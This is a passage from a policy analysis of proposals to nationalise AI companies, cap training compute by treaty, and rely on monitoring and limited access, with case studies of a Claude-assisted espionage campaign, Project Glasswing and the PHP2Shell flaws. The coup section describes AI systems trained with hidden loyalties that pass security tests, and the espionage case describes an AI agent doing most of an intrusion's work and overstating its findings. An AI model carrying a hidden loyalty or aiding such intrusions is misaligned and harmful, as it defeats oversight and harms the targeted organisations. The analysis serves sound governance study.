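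No such project existed by early December 2026, but his forecast runs until 2028. He was right that national security fears would lead the government to intervene. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, but so far the government has used an export order and a procurement ban, both against the same laboratory.

His forecast about leaks is harder to check. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to build a secure national project, asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. But the *International AI Safety Report* identified no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights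 as of December 2025. A spy could steal research ideas without taking the weights, and neither the victim nor the thief would have much reason to disclose the theft.

One of Aschenbrenner's predictions has clearly failed. In a footnote, he played down open-weight models because he expected them to trail the leading models by a couple of years, but estimates from 2026 put the lag at roughly four to eight months. Even a project that guarded the leading models perfectly would therefore keep their abilities out of general circulation for much less time than he assumed.

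### Public danger and private owners

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in The Business Times for nationalising parts of the AI industry. DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast in which they discuss the response, also describes a milder option, in which the public sector would hold a substantial equity stake.

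Baig and Annett's safety argument, as Khanna (2026) summarises it in *Who should own AI?*, is that rogue actors could use advanced AI to disrupt banks and power grids, run convincing scams or design a lethal pathogen. States already control nuclear technology for a similar reason. They also worry that a few firms will convert economic power into political power. They argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data used to train the models.

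Only the first of these arguments supports state control of what a model can do. A tax, or a fund holding non-voting shares, could address the complaint about fairness. The argument about concentrated power can also be made against nationalisation, which moves that power to a government that already has an army and a police force.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a more hostile case against the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to oligarchs. He also attacks Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let regulators block a model only over harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission for an AI to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product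 in advance does not make smaller harms legal.

Ackerman's better argument is that the public cannot tell whether AI researchers' warnings are honest or are advertisements for how powerful the product is. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and another who resigned because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. This is a strong reason to let independent inspectors into the laboratories, but a weaker reason for state ownership. In Aschenbrenner's version of state ownership, where the researchers work in a secure facility under government vetting, the public would see even less than it does now.

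Some support comes from within the industry. In early March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. The remark is interesting because Altman has so much to lose from nationalisation, but he gave no argument for it and went on building AGI privately.

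### The case against ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Competition reveals which ideas work, he says, whereas officials would have to choose the firms and technical methods in advance. He also expects companies to capture their regulators and compete for political favour. Thierer would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

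His point about innovation is good economics but only partly answers the safety argument, because someone who fears the next model may be content for it to arrive later. Slower innovation is a safety problem mainly because foreign developers would not slow down too, and because defenders also need good AI. His warning about favouritism is more worrying here, since an administration that chooses which AI company to own would also be choosing which competitors to disadvantage.

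Khanna accepts more of the case for control. He divides the industry into three layers, with general-purpose models at the top, chips and data centres beneath them, and then thousands of small firms that build applications. The argument from catastrophe applies to the top layer but hardly at all to application firms, such as a delivery company that runs a chatbot. Even for the top layer, Khanna expects state ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, and he points out that nobody can contain software that people have already copied across borders. He prefers compulsory testing before release, independent audits, incident reports and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under close supervision.

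Yet Khanna also wants the state to "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a disaster. He does not explain how the state would get them. If he means a legal power to stop a release, this amounts to licensing, but physical control of the weights would give the state most of what ownership would.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks nationalisation has already begun, through government stakes in companies, subsidies, export controls, government purchasing and national security vetoes. A government that owns part of an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. Companies may welcome a small public stake as political protection. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made a similar complaint to CBS News, comparing the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

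A government's conflict of interest grows with its stake in the developer. Suppose that delaying a risky model by six months would cut the developer's value by $20 billion. A government that owned 5% would lose $1 billion by ordering the delay, and one that owned half would lose $10 billion. A government with enough votes to insist on caution would therefore also have the most to lose from it.

Kalash proposes keeping the stake passive. An independent fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the company would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no automatic rescue if it failed. This would probably remove most of the conflict, but the state would give up the control that was supposed to stop malicious use. Kalash accepts this and leaves safety to general laws and independent regulators.

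### How a few people could seize power

The most serious objection to state ownership is that the state itself might be the malicious actor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways such a coup could happen.

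A head of state or a general could replace staff, including soldiers, with AI systems that obey one person. Each replacement might look like an ordinary cost saving, but once all the soldiers had been replaced, none would be left to refuse an order.

The leaders of an AI project could also train a secret loyalty into their systems. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then side with whoever trained them. The fine-tuning experiments with trigger words and hidden signals produced behaviour far more limited than that of a loyal robot army, but they suggest that ordinary testing could miss a hidden loyalty.

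A few officials or executives might also keep the most capable AI to themselves. With a very large number of copies of it working on strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could gain power for months before anyone else understood what they could do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest models with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

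This danger exists under private ownership too. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the employees' cooperation, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. He would rely on the constitution, the courts and the customs that already restrain the armed forces, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. But he does not extend his argument to presidents: if AI can make a company's employees unnecessary, it can also make generals unnecessary.

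A single state project would also weaken most of the proposed checks. There would be no second supplier to buy from. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which later published *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that one project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and that fewer independent experts would be able to expose a hidden loyalty. The government could build checks into the project, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a government can reverse its own policies, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. The state could also change any rules against helping with a coup, since it would write the rules for its own AI.

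Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason, but it stresses how uncertain this is. Someone who thinks stolen AI could end civilisation might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship to prevent the theft. All of this also depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials in large numbers. No government has such AI yet, so legislators have time to write the rules before anyone could use it to break them.

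### What ownership would and would not reach

If the US government bought the leading American AI companies, it could decide who had access to their weights and which models they released. It could also watch the research from inside, without waiting for a company to report a problem. These are advantages, but the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 without owning any shares. Ownership would mostly add the power to withdraw models without giving a reason or risking a lawsuit.

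Nationalisation would be expensive because the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property. Blueprint for Free Speech puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Schneier and Sanders would avoid much of this cost by waiting for a collapse, but a company whose AI looked dangerously powerful would probably not be cheap. The president would probably also need a new law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

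If the US government bought American AI companies, it would not gain control of Moonshot in China or Mistral in France. The purchase also would not remove Kimi K3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it, or stop a cult from retraining its copy. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* is fairly sympathetic to state control, but it concedes that governments, though powerful within their borders, would find it much harder to stop software and techniques from spreading abroad.

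Nationalisation might also affect foreign developers. If Chinese companies do train their models on the answers of American ones, a state owner that ended public access would deprive them of that material, and the open-weight models might fall further behind. Ending access would also deprive American defenders of the tools they use. Nationalisation could also give other governments a reason to build their own models. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) discusses Senator Sanders's proposal and whether the case for public stakes applies only to the US government or to others as well. If the purpose is democratic control over a disruptive technology, France and India have the same reason to want it, and shares owned by the US government would not give it to them. More state projects would mean more sets of weights to steal and more governments able to misuse them.

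The risk that a malicious actor could misuse AGI is therefore a reason for state ownership of AI companies only while those companies alone have the dangerous ability. Even then, ownership could help only against people who would otherwise have stolen the ability or obtained it as customers. At the lags measured in 2026, the companies' exclusive hold on each new ability might last about half a year. It could last much longer for an AGI if building one took computers that nobody else had.

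### Whether a state would guard the weights better

Within that period, the case for state ownership depends on whether a state would keep the weights safer. Merging several projects into one has an advantage, because a thief who wants any leading model only has to breach the worst-defended company. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 27%. A single project with a lower chance than that would be an improvement, even if it were less secure than each company.

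Forethought lists reasons why a single national project might not keep the risk of theft lower. It would be a more attractive target, so foreign intelligence services would attack it harder and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

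Even a secretive government agency with a huge budget can lose control of dangerous software. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. A month later, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. This one case does not show that agencies lose such tools more often than companies do.

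Better evidence could come from a trial in which the same team of professional attackers, with the same budget and time, tried to steal a dummy file of model weights from government facilities and from private laboratories. Some of the attackers would pose as employees. The organisers would record how often each type of site lost the file and how often it detected the attack. Detection rates are needed to interpret the record of reported thefts, because an organisation that detects few intrusions will report few thefts.

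The trial should include a third group of private laboratories that must meet government security standards and that receive help from the intelligence services. Forethought points out that the government could provide or require strong security without merging the companies. If this group did as well as the state facilities, state ownership would not have improved security.

A convincing result would take many attempts. If private laboratories lost the file in 30% of attempts and state facilities in 10%, the organisers would need about 60 attempts on each type of site for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few exercises could still reveal a very large difference. No trial would reproduce the extra effort that a foreign state might put into attacking a national AGI project, so trials would tend to make state facilities look more secure than they would be. If state facilities still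 did no better than the regulated companies, the security argument for nationalisation would be very hard to defend.

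## Proposals for joint international control

A government can nationalise AI only within its own borders, but several governments could agree to control it together. Governments considered joint control of nuclear technology when it was new, but failed to agree on it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up if every other country promised never to build any and accepted inspections.

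The plan also called for an International Atomic Development Authority to mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the refined material, and build and run the nuclear plants. Baruch took this idea from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the US government that spring. Inspectors would not have to guess whether a state intended to use its plant for peaceful purposes, because any plant the Authority didn't run would be a violation.

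Under Baruch's plan, the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not have used their usual veto to block the punishment of a violator.

The Soviet Union refused to support the plan. It argued that the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations and would therefore control both the Authority and the punishments. It proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that everyone discuss inspections afterwards. The Americans would not disarm before any inspectors existed, and the Soviets would not open their territory and stop their own research while their rival still had the bomb. The talks had stalled by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

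Some historians doubt that the American offer was sincere, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell later wrote that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would reject. But Stalin was rushing to build a bomb throughout the talks and might have refused even better terms. An AI agreement would face the same problem of who moves first, but it would be milder because the United States and China both already have advanced AI.

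### How far AI resembles uranium

Many plans for controlling AI draw on nuclear treaties. The comparison works badly for model weights, which a malicious actor would most want, but much better for hardware.

| | Nuclear material | Model weights | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enrichment plants or reactors | None after training | A handful of manufacturers |
| Ease of copying | Impossible | Cheap, fast and exact | Impossible without a chip factory |
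| Detectability | Radiation and large plants | Almost none, since a few portable drives can hold a very large model | High for large data centres, low for small clusters |
| Civilian value | High, but mostly for material unsuitable for bombs | High, often for the same model a criminal would want | High, for the same chips |

Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what a plant holds, but they can't detect the copying of a model's weights this way, because copying leaves the original untouched. Inspectors can also measure how close uranium is to being usable in a weapon. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. But no measurement can separate a model that finds software flaws for defenders from one that finds them for criminals, because the same model may do both.

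Controlling chips would partly resemble controlling uranium, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Chips would be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can design them to report their location and to work only with permission. To check a chip's location, a station at a known location sends it a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away.

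The likeness mostly ends when training does, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than making it.

### A cap on computing power

Aguirre, who argued that guardrails would not survive the release of an AGI, thinks nobody should build one under present conditions. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay Keep the Future Human, he argues that a race between rival states can end only in catastrophic conflict or with AI in control. To stop the race, he would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train an AI, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The second limit is roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The training limit would include the computation behind any larger model that supplied training data, so a company could not evade it through distillation.

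Aguirre would start with American law and then seek an international agreement. The United States would pause larger training runs, register those above 10²⁵ operations, and require chipmakers to build controls into their chips. A cluster as powerful as about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each country would write the agreed limits into its own law, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

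The training limit is about 50 times the largest Chinese training run known in October 2026, so it would not have stopped Kimi K3. Aguirre intends it mainly to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and he concedes that it probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of serious harm. To address that risk, he relies on strict liability and licensing. A developer would need official approval before training a highly capable, general and autonomous system, and before deployment would have to show that the system resisted malicious use. Regulators would assume that users of a downloadable model will remove any safeguard they can.

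### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would honor an AI moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose to rely on threats instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to use AI to dominate the others could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still retaliate.

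A rival would begin with spying, then secretly interfere with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. Missile strikes and wider hostilities would follow only if these failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, since large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it in the meantime. They also hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections to prove that their data centres were running ordinary services.

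They do not expect threats to restrain terrorists, so they propose denying terrorist groups and small pariah states access to advanced chips and model weights. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record where each chip goes, and officials would check that it was still there. AI companies would protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. An international agreement would forbid publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

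Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because a nuclear strike is unmistakable. AI improves in steps that mostly look like ordinary product development, so governments would have to guess which step called for a response. Deterrence by sabotage also depends on laboratories staying penetrable. Spies who can reach a training run may be able to steal the finished model, which would create another copy for others to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues include such theft on their escalation ladder.

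### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has since drafted a full and much more detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its main purpose is to prevent a misaligned superintelligence from killing everyone, but Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce misuse as well.

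The draft sets these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Training with more than 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so these rules would have forbidden it. People could keep using existing models. Owners would keep their chips, but within 120 days every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. Like Baruch's ownership rule, this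 would spare inspectors from guessing at intentions.

The draft treaty allows vetoes, the opposite of what Baruch proposed. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. Neither government would be likely to join otherwise, but this leaves the treaty weakest against its two most important members.

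If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could take such action against another member or a non-member, and the Council would review it afterwards. The members would agree in advance not to retaliate against proportionate action.

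Aguirre's plan combines national laws with a treaty, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on threats, and the institute's draft is a treaty backed by threats. If China or the United States cheated and vetoed an inspection, the other would be left with roughly the options Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The draft would do little to stop a malicious actor who had already downloaded a model. Its limit on further training would prevent the actor from greatly improving the model, but the $200 of fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's safety training would have been far below the level that needs approval. The rule on chips might help a little, because it also limits a private cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. A model with two trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which is over the limit, but it would fit if compressed to half a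 byte per parameter.

### How a cap erodes

Even for new models, a cap on training computation weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ (10²⁷ ÷ 3⁵) in five years.

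The table shows what this would mean for a hidden project with 1,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
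|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48 days |

A project that is hopeless today would take less than two months. By then, even 100 chips, costing about $3 million, could do the work in 16 months. The calculation assumes that the hidden group knows the latest methods, which is likely if researchers publish them. It also ignores falling hardware prices. If the price of computing power fell by 30% a year, the $31 million cluster would cost about $5 million after five years.

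The coalition could lower the cap by a factor of three each year. After five years, a cap that began at 10²⁷ would forbid training runs as small as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 10,000 chips would by then have to find clusters of about 41.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes AI more efficient to train. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the hidden project would still need almost 13 years at the end of the five-year period. But one discovery could undo much of the benefit. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

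A research ban would require governments to monitor people and ideas as well as machines. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employed only about 5,000 AI researchers in 2025. That number will matter less as AI systems do more of the research. The draft concedes that governments would then need to restrict how people run existing models, not just how they train new ones.

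### Objections and replies

Secret government projects are a danger to any such agreement. To detect them, Scher and colleagues would rely on spy satellites, records of chip sales, surprise inspections, and asylum for whistleblowers. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned much about the programme from a defector in 1989, which supports the emphasis on whistleblowers. But by then the programme had been running for well over a decade, and an AI project could be much quicker.

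A low cap makes cheating more rewarding because no one else is advancing. With 10,000 H100s, a government could train a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit, in under 12 days. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade to rebuild them. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can still use existing AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves much less time to catch a violator.

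Enforcement might also cause the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Aguirre warns that rivals could begin by sabotaging each other's training runs or chip factories and escalate to a catastrophic war, since each side would believe its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on the steps of escalation, preferring cyberattacks to missiles, and building data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues add a promise not to retaliate. These precautions would help between governments that had agreed to them, but a government outside the agreement would not be bound by them. The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on a Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous.

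Poorer countries would have little say. Under the draft treaty, two governments could amend the rules for everyone, and a country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Many governments already resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for recognising five nuclear powers and asking everyone else to abstain. In some ways the AI treaty would be fairer, because the same training limits would bind the United States and China. Supporters can also argue that poorer countries would share the protection from pandemics and cyberattacks, keep using existing models, and perhaps receive access to computing power for joining. But the United States and China would start with the best models and most of the chips, and the draft guarantees no other country a share. The supporters' case would be more convincing if the treaty gave poorer members a fixed allocation of computing power.

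It is also unclear who could legitimately enforce these plans. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could be trusted with AGI without provoking an attack from those outside it. None of the three plans needs the worldwide policing that Bostrom considers, because governments would enforce most of the rules at home. This is a good answer for countries that have consented, but it doesn't justify bombing a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto this, a difficulty Baruch tried to remove.

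### What governments have agreed

No international negotiation has come close to any of these plans. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two further agreements between the governments, to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular discussion of risks and benefits. The discussion is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign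 ministry confirmed both agreements, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

Neither government announced a limit on training, chips or weights. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed that the country was at least a year ahead and saw no reason for the leading country to open up its work. Most estimates of the lead are shorter,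 but even a lead of a few months makes the country ahead reluctant to stop.

The incident channel could still be useful when malicious actors carry out an attack. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American power stations, officials in Washington might suspect the Chinese government. Chinese officials could use the channel to deny involvement and share what they knew before either side retaliated.

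An agreement not to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist also looks more achievable than a cap. Both governments have cited malicious actors as a reason for their own export controls, and neither would have to slow its research. But they would need a common test for which models are too dangerous to publish, and would have to run it before each release.

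## Monitoring, limited access and repair as an alternative to coercion

No such test exists yet. For now, AI companies monitor their customers and decide who gets their strongest models, and software makers repair the flaws that AI finds. Most of this is voluntary. Three connected events since September 2025 give some evidence of how well these measures work without coercive control.

### A spying campaign through Claude

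In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that some of its customers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the attempts succeeded.

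The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with standard security tools that anyone can download. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. If people supplied only 10% to 20% of the effort, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as by hand.

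Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though later models may make fewer of them.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. In the ten days after detection, investigators closed accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This came too late to prevent the successful break-ins, but it gave victims a chance to remove the intruders.

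A company that hosts a model can see a pattern of attacks that no single victim can. Each of the 30 targets could at most notice something odd on its own network, while Anthropic could connect the attacks on all of them. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody else would have had a record of its requests or been able to cut off its access. Each target could still have caught the intruders on its own, but investigators might never have learned that the attacks were connected.

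The group presumably used Claude because it was better than anything they could download. That reason weakens as open-weight models get good enough for the job, even if they stay several months behind the best closed ones. A state can also afford the hardware to run open-weight models.

Anthropic can monitor only its own models, so a customer it bans may move to a competitor. Its September 2026 misuse report covered more than 30 groups that Anthropic tracks. Monitoring evidently catches people regularly, but a list of those it caught cannot show how many it missed.

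Monitoring also works better against hacking, which can take thousands of requests, than against misuse that depends on a few answers. Somebody who needed one missing step in a method for making a virus would have it before anyone closed the account, so the company would have to block that answer in advance.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic took a stronger precaution and released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), writing on launch day, quotes Anthropic's explanation that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The programme was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

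About 50 organisations took part at first. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

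Anthropic also used Mythos to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

Repair was much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes.

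These early figures make the problem look worse than it is, because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time was left. Anthropic also thinks it failed to count some fixes. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report them more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code were faster. Customers of an Anthropic security tool, which used a less capable model than Mythos, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

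Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not repaired. A long list of such flaws creates another risk, because it would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, each of which had to meet security requirements. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that they came from 15 countries. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, few of which were in the first group. Only about 200 organisations then had access, and most of the world's hospitals, schools and local governments did not. On 12 June, the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut members off from the newest version of the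 model for two weeks.

Being left out of the programme matters less for software that a member makes. A school without Mythos still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, as long as the school installs the update. But nobody in the programme was checking the school's own website, or whether its server had missed five years of updates.

The head start helps defenders only while attackers lack a similar model. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 9 June, nine weeks after the programme began, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers. The head start over attackers using open-weight models has lasted longer, because none of those models had matched Mythos Preview by early December. Defenders have therefore had at least eight months to make repairs, but only because Anthropic chose to give up sales. Project Glasswing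 could not have stopped a less careful company from selling an equally capable model to everyone.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers repaired two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Most of the history comes from Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) and @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, which draw on a statement by the PHP Foundation. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports the first recorded attack.

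| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer following up a security audit sees signs of one flaw. Nobody knows how to exploit it, and work on a repair stalls because each option might break other software. |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins examining PHP with help from AI. |
| 11 August | Calif reports that attackers could exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reports the same cause. |
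| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack. |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack. |
| 19–20 October | Rumours spread on social media, and Calif publishes a demonstration video by mistake. |
| 21 October | Chainguard, a firm with advance access to the repair, releases it too early. PHP's developers publish it for everyone the same day, a day ahead of schedule. |

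AI helped create this emergency as well as deal with it. Wiz researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explain that the flaws had existed for decades, but exploiting them required a chain of steps near the limit of what human experts could manage. Leading AI models made this much easier. Treating the problem as less than urgent was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 an attacker with a good model might have found the same chain.

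The people responsible for the repair had few resources. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. According to @IT, PHP's security team also had to deal with more than 100 invalid, repeated or irreproducible reports from July onwards. AI tools, including Claude Mythos, helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people decided how to repair the code.

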